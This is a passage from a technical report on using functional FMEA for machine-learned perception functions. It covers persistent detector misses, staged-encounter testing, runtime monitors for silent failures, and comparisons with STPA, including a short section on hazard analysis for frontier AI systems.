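chance of missing every frame = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *r*ⁿ

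With an average of 5% and *q* at 1%, *r* is about 4%. The second term almost vanishes over ten frames, but *q* remains, so the network misses all ten frames in about one encounter in 100. All the networks in this table have the same 5% miss rate per frame:

| Encounters always missed (*q*) | Miss rate per frame in the rest (*r*) | Chance of missing all ten frames |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 1 in 10 trillion |
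| 0.01% | 4.99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 4.04% | 1 in 100 |
| 5% | 0 | 1 in 20 |

A faster camera does not help, because extra frames reduce only the second term. Ordinary improvements to the network may not help either. If engineers reduced *r* from 4% to 1% without changing *q*, the average miss rate would fall from 5% to 2%, but the network would still completely miss one person in 100.

Real networks fall between the two extremes. For example, a detector may miss a person for half a second, until they step into better light. Tracking software usually assumes that misses are independent. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) instead models persistent misses by giving each object a hidden state, "detectable" or "not detectable", that tends to last from one frame to the next.

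In one of Motro and Ghosh's examples, from the KITTI driving dataset, a lidar detector misses a car for three frames, probably because the car is far away and dark surfaces absorb the laser light. Before the misses, the tracking software put the probability that the car existed at 99.9%. If the software assumes that misses are independent and occur at a rate of 5%, the probability falls to 11%, and it nearly stops tracking a car that is still there. With the hidden state, the probability falls only to 87.5%. This change notably improved tracking with all three detectors they tried, which suggests that misses persist in real recordings.

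### A missed sign in a fault tree

Pai assumed that frames were independent to set requirements for the airport sign detector. The method uses a fault tree, a diagram that starts with an unwanted event and works back through the combinations of smaller events that could produce it. If each smaller event has a probability, engineers can calculate the probability of the unwanted event.

Aviation practice includes hardware failures in these fault trees but leaves out software errors, which have no accepted failure probability. Pai nevertheless includes the failure to confirm a sign and treats it as random. The justification is that the probability of failure defined earlier comes from how often the network receives each image, even though nothing inside the network is random.

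The top event is a malfunction of the alert, which may happen at most once in 1,000 flight hours. That is the usual aviation limit for failures with minor effects, and the effects are minor here because the pilots also look for the signs. An earlier analysis allocated 4 in 10,000 flights to missed signs. The target is half that, 2 in 10,000 taxi operations, to allow for an average of two signs and four hours per flight.

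The component fails if the network misses the sign in at least seven of 12 images. With independent misses at a rate *p*, the chance of failure is:

P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 7 to 12

C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* images are misses. The chance of failure meets the target of 1 in 5,000 when *p* is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1. The chance of failure is then about 1 in 20,000, so a network that misses one in ten sign images seems good enough.

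This result assumes that the camera works, that its images arrive uncorrupted and in order, and that nothing in the scene resembles a No Entry sign. Pai considers only occasions when a sign is present, and says that leaving out false detections makes the requirements too optimistic. The result also assumes a constant miss rate, so the figures hold only while the mix of images stays the same.

Pai acknowledges that the independence assumption is false, because consecutive images of one sign are nearly alike. Pai defends the formula on the grounds that it serves only to set requirements, and that engineers must test the finished component on realistic sequences without assuming independence. That rule is sound, but it means that meeting the per-image limit shows little by itself. A network that misses 1% of signs in every image, and misses 9% of the images of other signs, meets the limit of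 0.1 but fails to confirm one sign in 100, which is 50 times the target. This problem would show up only when the whole component is checked against its own requirement of at most 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations.

The amount of test data depends on which requirement the team checks. Pai calculates that estimating the per-image error rate to within 0.012, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the estimate is further off, takes at least 26,393 independent images. Images of the same sign are not independent, so twelve of them count as fewer than twelve. If the team checks the component directly, it can use a standard rule of thumb and divide 3 by the target failure rate. It would then need about 15,000 taxi operations past a sign without a failure to be 95% confident that the component meets the target.

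### Counting encounters

A team can avoid the problem of dependent frames by counting encounters from the start. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. For a dangerous situation that is rare in traffic, they stage it many times on a test track and record whether each sensor detects the obstacle in time. They estimate the failure probability as:

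(failures + 1) / (encounters + 2)

The added numbers prevent a team from claiming a failure rate of zero after a short test. Without any tests the formula gives one half. After 1,000 encounters without a failure it gives about 1 in 1,000. (One example in the paper prints this result as 1 in 10,000, but the arithmetic gives 1 in 1,000.)

The paper also shows how a system can be more reliable than any test of it could prove. Three sensors look for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if at least two of them agree. In 1,000 encounters, one sensor never fails, another fails once and the third fails twice. If their failures are independent, the chance that the car does not brake is about 1 in 90,000. Showing this by testing the complete car would take roughly 100 times as many encounters. Werling and colleagues chose these numbers to explain the method and warn against taking them as realistic.

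Independence between sensors matters as much as independence between frames. If the second sensor's one missed encounter had also been one of the third sensor's two, the car would have failed to brake once in the 1,000 encounters, and the estimate for the whole system would be about 1 in 500. Werling and colleagues give stationary objects as a possible shared cause, since these can be hard for both radar and lidar to separate from the background. They recommend splitting the data by any shared cause and estimating a separate probability for each part.

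They choose the conditions by testing combinations of factors. In an example with artificial data, the angle of an obstacle affects the detection distance only when the car is driving fast. A team ran 100 trials, varying one factor at a time from a baseline with a slow car, and concluded that the angle probably did not matter. The team found the effect when it ran 96 trials covering every combination of four factors.

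Such tests are hard to replace with judgement. Reflective clothing may make a pedestrian harder for a car to detect at night, although most engineers would probably expect it to help. Spivey (2024) tested the automatic emergency brakes of three 2023 cars at 40 km/h, with a mannequin crossing in black, white or reflective clothing under different levels of road lighting. According to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), the Subaru stopped in every trial except one, in which the mannequin wore reflective strips. The Mazda did better with a reflective jacket than with white clothing, so reflective clothing may improve detection in some cars and worsen it in others. AASHTO Journal's *AAA* reports other night tests, in which the effects of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

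These results show that a team cannot safely reuse an occurrence rating from another car or an older one. In the AAA tests, the share of night-time impacts avoided rose from zero in 2019 to 60% in 2025. The results are for whole braking systems, so they do not give a detector's miss rate.

The team must also decide which misses to count. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tracked missed objects through the nuScenes recordings and found that 70% to 84% were harmless, judged by how hard the car would have to brake. Counting every miss would therefore overstate the risk. Salay and colleagues define failures as patterns over a whole drive, such as missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of frames. For the pedestrian at night, the failure-mode column already defines the pattern as a minimum number of consecutive lists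 without the person.

### Why a wrong answer raises no alarm

The detection rating can refer to two kinds of control. The traditional worksheet rates tests before release, which may reveal that the detector misses people in dark coats. SAE International's supplement covers monitors in the car, which may detect a miss as it happens.

Monitoring is difficult because a model that misses a pedestrian or an airport sign gives the rest of the system the same output as if none were there. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) uses the term "silent failure" for a confident wrong output that comes without a crash or an error code.

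The detector's confidence scores may give no warning when it misses or mislabels a person. Each score belongs to an entry in the detector's list, so a person missing from the list may have no score. If the detector reports the person as a post, the same learned values produce both the label and the score, so the network can be highly confident in the wrong label. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists this overconfidence among the main reasons why a network needs a separate monitor.

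*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested whether a lidar detector's confidence scores can identify frames with missed objects. It treated a frame as more suspicious the lower its highest confidence score was. A randomly chosen frame with a missed object looked more suspicious than a randomly chosen frame without one 43.6% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The likely reason is that crowded frames contain more objects to miss and also more chances of one very high score.

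### What monitors catch

Yatbaz and colleagues built a better monitor, which uses a summary of the detector's internal values over four frames (1.5 seconds). It checks for signs that the detector has missed a road user up to 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side. On the same comparison, it scored 70.4%, against 68.6% for a version that uses one frame at a time.

Its usefulness depends on how many false alarms the car can tolerate. The test set had 6,019 frames, 918 of them with a missed object:

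| Share of bad frames caught | False alarms among good frames | Approximate number of frames |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 460 caught, 1,220 false alarms |
| 80% | 50.2% | 730 caught, 2,560 false alarms |
| 95% | 75.9% | 870 caught, 3,870 false alarms |

Every version of the monitor would have raised an alarm on more than 90% of good frames if set to catch 99% of bad ones. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present it as an extra source of evidence that takes little computation and should not trigger alarms by itself. The monitor also does not identify which object is missing, or distinguish an object the detector missed from one it placed more than 3 metres from its true position.

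Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, report better results for people in ordinary photographs. Their monitor compares the internal values of a detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and rejects an image if the two do not match. They set it to wrongly reject about 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone. The detector found 64.3% of the people without the monitor and 84.5% in the images the monitor accepted, where it still missed almost one person in six. In images with rain, snow or fog, the monitor raised the figure only from 66.1% to 71.4%.

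They also tried three common monitors that look for unfamiliar images. With these monitors, the detector found between 65.1% and 65.5% of the people in accepted photographs, hardly more than without a monitor. Many misses happen in images much like those in the training data. A network may perform badly on an unlit road even if its training data included many similar roads, and it may make no errors on a road that looks unusual. Ferreira and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by the wrong outputs they catch.

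A monitor can also check the outputs against a rule, without looking inside the network. Yang and Wang required that anything classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres stay detected, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of frames. In 100 simulated drives with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the requirement in 31, and the monitor flagged 29 of these. In one drive, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a pedestrian it had been tracking disappeared without leaving the area.

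The high catch rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the experiment defined a failure by the same rule that the monitor checks. The rule also applies only after the detector classifies something as a pedestrian, so it doesn't protect a person the detector never finds. In both drives that the monitor missed, the detector had labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang propose a further rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. A simulator can check this rule because it has the true label of each object, which a car on the road does not have.

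The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary drives, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.6% of drives. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the car does after an alarm. Slowing down a little for no reason is a nuisance, but an emergency stop on a motorway could cause a crash. Engineers may delay braking to avoid false alarms, as Uber did by one second in Tempe.

*RESCUE* (2026) calculated the false-alarm rate below which a monitor's interventions in a robot-control model would do more good than harm. The limit was 1.01%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%, so using it would have made the system worse even though it caught 87.9% of failures.

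The detection rating does not account for false alarms. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns camera-based aircraft landing, uses three measures: the share of dangerous images that the monitor rejects, the share that it accepts, and the share of safe images that it wrongly rejects. An FMEA detection rating reflects only the first two. A monitor that sounded an alarm at every image would earn the best rating, because it would never miss a failure. The team should therefore give the monitor its own rows in the worksheet, list false alarms as a commission, and rate their effect on the car like any other.

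### Ratings for the missed pedestrian

In the running example's most severe line, which has a severity of 10, the detector misses for two seconds a person standing in the lane on a slippery, unlit road. Suppose the team's occurrence scale assigns a 10 to a failure that happens in at least one in ten encounters, a 7 to one in 100, a 6 to one in 500, a 5 to one in 2,000 and a 4 to one in 10,000, and that the team rounds up when a result falls between two steps.

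An average miss rate of 5% per image does not justify a rating better than 10. At 50 km/h the car covers the 60 metres to the person in 4.3 seconds, during which the detector produces 86 lists. On average, about four of these lists would omit the person. If all the misses came in two-second gaps of 40 lists, about 11% of encounters would contain such a gap.

Staged encounters give the team a stronger case. Suppose it runs 1,000 of them at night, on a wet track, with dummies in dark clothing, and finds no two-second gap. The formula from Werling and colleagues gives a failure probability of about 1 in 1,000, which rounds up to a rating of 6. A rating of 4 would require about 10,000 encounters without a failure, or 100 nights of testing at 100 encounters a night, for one line of the worksheet. The rating applies only to the conditions the team staged, which should be recorded in the entry.

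The same tests are less likely to reveal a rarer failure, so their detection rating depends on occurrence, even though FMEA rates the two separately. If the detector fails in one encounter in 100, a test of 1,000 encounters is almost certain to reveal the failure. If it fails in one in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 63%, and if it fails in one in 10,000, about 10%.

| Rating | Value | Basis |
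|---|---|---|
| Severity | 10 | The car hits a person standing in the lane |
| Occurrence | 6 | No two-second gap in 1,000 staged encounters in these conditions |
| Detection before release | 5 | The tests have a 63% chance of revealing a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 |
| Detection before release, for a condition nobody thought to stage | 10 | No test covers it |
| Detection on the road | 10 | The detector gives no sign of the miss, and no monitor has been tested on these encounters |

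The 5 is a judgement, since no standard table converts a 63% chance into a rating for this purpose. The last value could improve if the team ran a monitor on recordings of its own failed encounters and showed that the monitor raised an alarm within the 1.1 seconds the car has to spare. But the 1,000 encounters included no failures, so the team would first have to stage harder encounters until the detector failed.

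Under Action Priority, a severity of 10 and an occurrence of 6 give this line a High priority even when detection is as good as 2, so uncertainty about detection does not change the decision. Retraining the network invalidates the occurrence rating, but the team may not need another ten nights on the track. Werling and colleagues record the raw sensor data from every staged encounter so they can run each new version of the software on the same data.

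## What does functional FMEA find and miss compared with other hazard analyses?

A team can complete an FMEA worksheet correctly and still miss a hazard that fits none of its rows. Researchers have studied what FMEA misses by analysing the same system with a second method, usually STPA, which is used to find unsafe commands.

### Two methods on the same system

Four comparisons report who did the analysis and how much each method found. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) examines a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023)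 examines a product that generates images from text. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines a robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. It uses SHARD instead of FMEA, but SHARD's guidewords serve much the same purpose as FMEA's failure-mode column.

| Comparison | Analysts | FMEA or SHARD | STPA | Learned function |
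|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulaman and colleagues | One for each method | 21 hazards | 22 hazards | None described |
| Abdulkhaleq and Wagner | 21 students in three groups | 33% of requirements | 44% of requirements | None described |
| Rismani and colleagues | One lead analyst for both methods | 47 failure modes | 47 unsafe control actions | Yes |
| Stefanakos and colleagues | The research team | 20 requirements | 14 requirements | Not stated |

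STPA and FMEA found nearly the same number of hazards for the collision-avoidance system, but their lists differ a good deal. The text of the paper gives 13 shared hazards, nine that only STPA found, and eight that only FMEA found. In the detailed matching, two of the STPA hazards each cover two FMEA hazards, so the 13 shared FMEA hazards correspond to 11 STPA hazards, and only STPA found 11 others rather than nine.

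Only the FMEA included a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking and an attacker who imitates a measuring device. According to the matching, three hazards in which the car brakes unnecessarily appeared only in the STPA. But Sulaman and colleagues use false brake activation as an example to explain what a failure mode is, so another reader might have matched the lists differently. The guideword "commission" would also have prompted a functional FMEA team to think of unnecessary braking.

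The overlap allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. After merging the duplicates, the FMEA list has 19 distinct hazards, and STPA found 11 of them, or 58%. If the 22 hazards STPA found are also 58% of all hazards, the total is about 38. The two lists together contain 30, so neither analyst found the other eight or so. The true number is probably higher, because hazards that are easy to find tend to appear on both lists.

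STPA gave more detailed causes than FMEA, especially for lost or delayed signals. Sulaman and colleagues attribute this to STPA's keywords, such as "not provided" and "provided too late". The two analyses took about the same time, though nobody measured it precisely.

In the student experiment, STPA produced 36% more safety requirements than FMEA and took 23% longer, with an average of 116 minutes compared with 94. Fault tree analysis produced the remaining 23% of the requirements. The three methods' shares add up to 100%, so a requirement was apparently counted again whenever a second method found it, and the shares don't show how much the methods' findings overlap. The experiment also had no independent list of the requirements that the students should have found, and a longer list may contain more trivial entries.

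Only the comparison by Rismani and colleagues makes the learned functions explicit. They analysed the preparation of training data, the finished product, and an artist's use of it. The finished product had three learned functions: a filter for text prompts, the image generator, and a filter for the generated images. The lead analyst applied familiar failure modes, such as loss, partial function and exceeding function, to each. One example of partial function was a prompt filter that recognises unsuitable prompts in English but misses those in Arabic written in Latin letters.

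Both methods found that a filter meant to remove foreign-language text might also remove new English words, including those used by particular social groups. STPA also found failures of communication between people. For example, the team responsible for ethical and legal requirements might deliver them too late for the engineers to build the filters. Once the product is finished, the engineers who adjust the image generator might never see which images the output filter blocks. Neither problem fits naturally into a row of an FMEA of the three functions, because both concern the people around the functions.

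The equal totals of 47 are a coincidence. As in the NHTSA lane-centering study, failure modes and unsafe control actions are different things. Rismani and colleagues did not count how many described the same problem. They also compared their findings with published reports but did not test a real product.

The robot study recorded which method led to each of its 27 new or revised safety requirements. SHARD alone led to 13, STPA alone to seven, and both methods to the other seven. A team using STPA alone would therefore have missed nearly half of the requirements. This doesn't show that SHARD is the better method, because the split partly reflects how the researchers divided the work. They used SHARD for technical and procedural deviations and STPA for interactions with the patient and the radiographer.

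Two other comparisons are harder to use. Sun, Li and Zio (2021), in *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods*, applied the four methods to automatic emergency braking, but judged them with a model of how readily people accept a technology. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* rates STPA above functional hazard analysis, which, like functional FMEA, starts from a system's functions. This result is relevant to the early columns of a functional FMEA worksheet, but the comparison did not test the whole worksheet.

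### A crash with no failed function

A hazard can be missing from every row of a functional FMEA, as this hypothetical accident shows. An automated car is driving at 50 km/h on a slippery, unlit road, and a person is standing in its lane 60 metres ahead. By the earlier braking formula, the car needs about 45 metres to stop, which leaves 1.1 seconds to spare.

The detector's requirement allows a gap of less than one second. The planning software may also take up to one second to confirm a new object before it brakes hard, much as Uber's did in Tempe. Here, the detector first lists the person after 0.9 seconds, and the planner takes another 0.9 seconds to confirm the detection.

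| What is late | Distance left when the planner orders braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The detector, by 0.9 seconds | 47.5 m | The car stops in time |
| The planner, by 0.9 seconds | 47.5 m | The car stops in time |
| Both | 35 m | The car hits the person at about 27 km/h |

Both functions meet their requirements, so neither has failed under the definition of a failure mode. A team that works row by row would probably miss the combination. In the planner's rows, the team assumes that the list of pedestrians is correct and on time, because a late list belongs in the detector's rows. When it traces the effect of a gap in the detector's output, it assumes that the planner responds promptly. Each assumption is reasonable, but together they exclude the combination that causes the crash.

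STPA approaches the same accident from the brake command:

1. Define the loss and the hazard. *The loss is a person's death. The hazard is a car that is closer to a person in its lane than its stopping distance.*
2. Draw the controllers, their commands and their feedback. *The planner commands the brakes, and the detector's list is part of its feedback.*
3. For each command, ask whether it would be unsafe to omit it, give it, give it at the wrong time, or apply it for the wrong duration. *The planner orders braking when the person is less than 45 metres away.*
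4. Look for scenarios that could lead to the unsafe command. *The list includes the person late, and the planner then waits for confirmation.*

The analyst finds both delays while explaining one late command, and can see that they add up. The resulting requirement covers the whole chain. The planner must order braking within 1.1 seconds of the person coming within 60 metres. The engineers might allow the detector 0.6 seconds and the planner 0.5. They would then have to reduce the tolerated gap for "detect pedestrians" in the FMEA worksheet from just under one second to 0.6 seconds.

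STPA doesn't guarantee this result. None of its four steps requires the analyst to add up the delays, and according to *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, the method does not guide the specification of scenarios, so someone still has to think of a slippery road at night. A functional FMEA can also come close if the team adds a row for the vehicle-level function "brake for people in the lane". Applying the guideword "late" to this function produces the same dangerous event as the third step of STPA. The difficulty is in the cause column, where late detection and slow confirmation usually have separate lines and a team looking for failures may leave out a delay that is within its limit.

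In other cases, a hazard arises even though no function deviates from its requirements. The original requirements for the mammography robot called for smooth arm movements and let the radiographer adjust the arms. The robot could meet these requirements and still move an arm along a path planned for the patient's earlier posture. Stefanakos and colleagues therefore added a waiting period after each change of posture, and a new check of posture, path and readiness after any interruption or unexpected movement. They attribute the waiting period to SHARD and the new check to both methods. Guidewords can expose such hazards when the analyst applies "early" to the order of steps in the whole procedure as well as to the output of one function.

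### The practical case for functional FMEA

FMEA is already familiar to the people who would use it. The National Academies' report lists it among the basic tools of safety-critical design, and the students in the experiment rated it easier to learn than STPA. It requires little more than a table and people who know the system. For the image generator, each analysis took the lead analyst 10 to 12 hours.

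However, the STPA analyses took the same 10 to 12 hours, so these studies don't show that FMEA takes much less effort than STPA. The students did work faster with FMEA, but they also found less. STPA may take more effort on larger systems. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items a team has to produce and maintain can grow exponentially. But an FMEA worksheet also grows with every function, scene and cause.

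Functional FMEA can start before any design exists. This is a clearer advantage over methods that need a finished design than over STPA, which needs only an outline of who controls what. Rismani and colleagues recommend starting STPA first, because the interactions between parts are often harder to change later than the parts themselves.

FMEA is easier to divide among specialists than STPA. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the group preparing training data could analyse its own process, whereas STPA needs someone with a view of the whole system. In the FMEA row for a missed pedestrian, a perception engineer can describe the gap in the detections, a planning engineer can say what the car does during that gap, and a brake engineer can supply the stopping distance. If they read the whole row together, they can see where their information conflicts without having to understand each other's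 software.

The team can also write tests directly from the rows. The row "No entry for a person crossing ahead for at least one second" already specifies what to measure, so the team only has to add the scenes and the number of trials. In the FMEA of the collision-avoidance system, the row for a wrongly estimated collision probability calls for functional tests and a code review. The ratings help the team decide which tests to run first, whereas STPA has no step for ranking what it finds.

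A team can test the effect column by simulation before building anything. Bombarda, Conti and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, inserted 13 realistic faults into a simulation of an electric bicycle. Five had different effects from those the controller's designer had expected. In one simulation, the controller's output stuck at a constant value once the motor passed 50 revolutions per minute. The speed rose to 300 revolutions per minute, well above the 170 that corresponds to the legal limit of 25 km/h, then dropped to 20 and began to oscillate.

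The controller was conventional, and a single expert supplied the expectations. Bombarda and colleagues estimate that it took six months to learn enough about the system to design the faults. But the procedure doesn't depend on how a function works inside, so engineers could remove a person from a learned detector's output for one second in a simulated drive and compare the car's behaviour with the effect the team had written down.

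### Does FMEA leave gaps for advanced AI?

Mylius (2025) argues in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* that FMEA, HAZOP and similar methods leave gaps that STPA is meant to fill. Companies surround frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, with input filters, monitors, identity checks and people who respond to incidents, and hazards may arise from the way these interact. Mylius concludes that breaking a complex system into components is an impractical way to understand its failures. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) similarly criticizes FMEA and other early methods for treating an accident as a chain of component failures and human errors.

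Functional FMEA starts from a list of functions, which is hard to write for a general-purpose model. A team can state a pedestrian detector's function in one sentence, but a model that answers almost any request has no such short list.

There is little evidence specific to FMEA, though. Mylius supports the claim about components with a citation to the International Council on Systems Engineering. The paper's main finding is that STPA can identify causes that *unstructured* methods may miss, meaning the workshops and expert discussions that AI companies describe in their safety frameworks. A well-run FMEA might improve on those methods too. Mylius also cites a pilot study at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to find defects whose early discovery "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is good evidence that STPA is useful, but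 it doesn't show what the same engineers would have found with FMEA.

The criticism also applies more to a component FMEA than to a functional one. A functional FMEA doesn't have to divide the model, because it can treat the model, the filter and the monitor as three functions, as Rismani and colleagues did with the image generator. Their analysis found a wide range of problems, and its main omission was the exchange of information between teams. An AI company that relied on FMEA alone could miss, for instance, a monitor that works correctly but sends its alarms to people without the authority to stop the model.

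STPA also has difficulties with AI. *From Silos to Systems* notes that engineers have usually applied it where people agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane that could crash. People agree less about many of the harms AI can cause, and the paper argues that analysts need to adapt STPA to the type of AI they are studying.

All these comparisons depend heavily on the analysts. When one person performs the FMEA and another the STPA, as for the collision-avoidance system, nobody can separate the method's effect from the person's. When the same person leads both, as for the image generator, ideas from one analysis can carry over to the other. The image-generator study's authors each had less than ten years' experience in safety engineering, and they call their work a proof of concept. The student experiment had more participants, but each group wrote a joint list, so each method's average comes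 from only three lists. Sulaman and colleagues point out that in earlier comparisons of STPA with methods such as FMEA, the people judging STPA had presented it or helped develop it.

The evidence better supports the more cautious conclusion that the methods complement each other. Sulaman and colleagues concluded this because neither list was complete, and *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) also describes FMEA and STPA as complementary. No one has yet tested whether STPA finds more than a functional FMEA for a learned function. Sulaman and colleagues propose giving each method to teams of three or four analysts. To test this on a pedestrian detector, several such teams could work from the same documents, and researchers could then compare their lists with the failures the detector later showed on the road.
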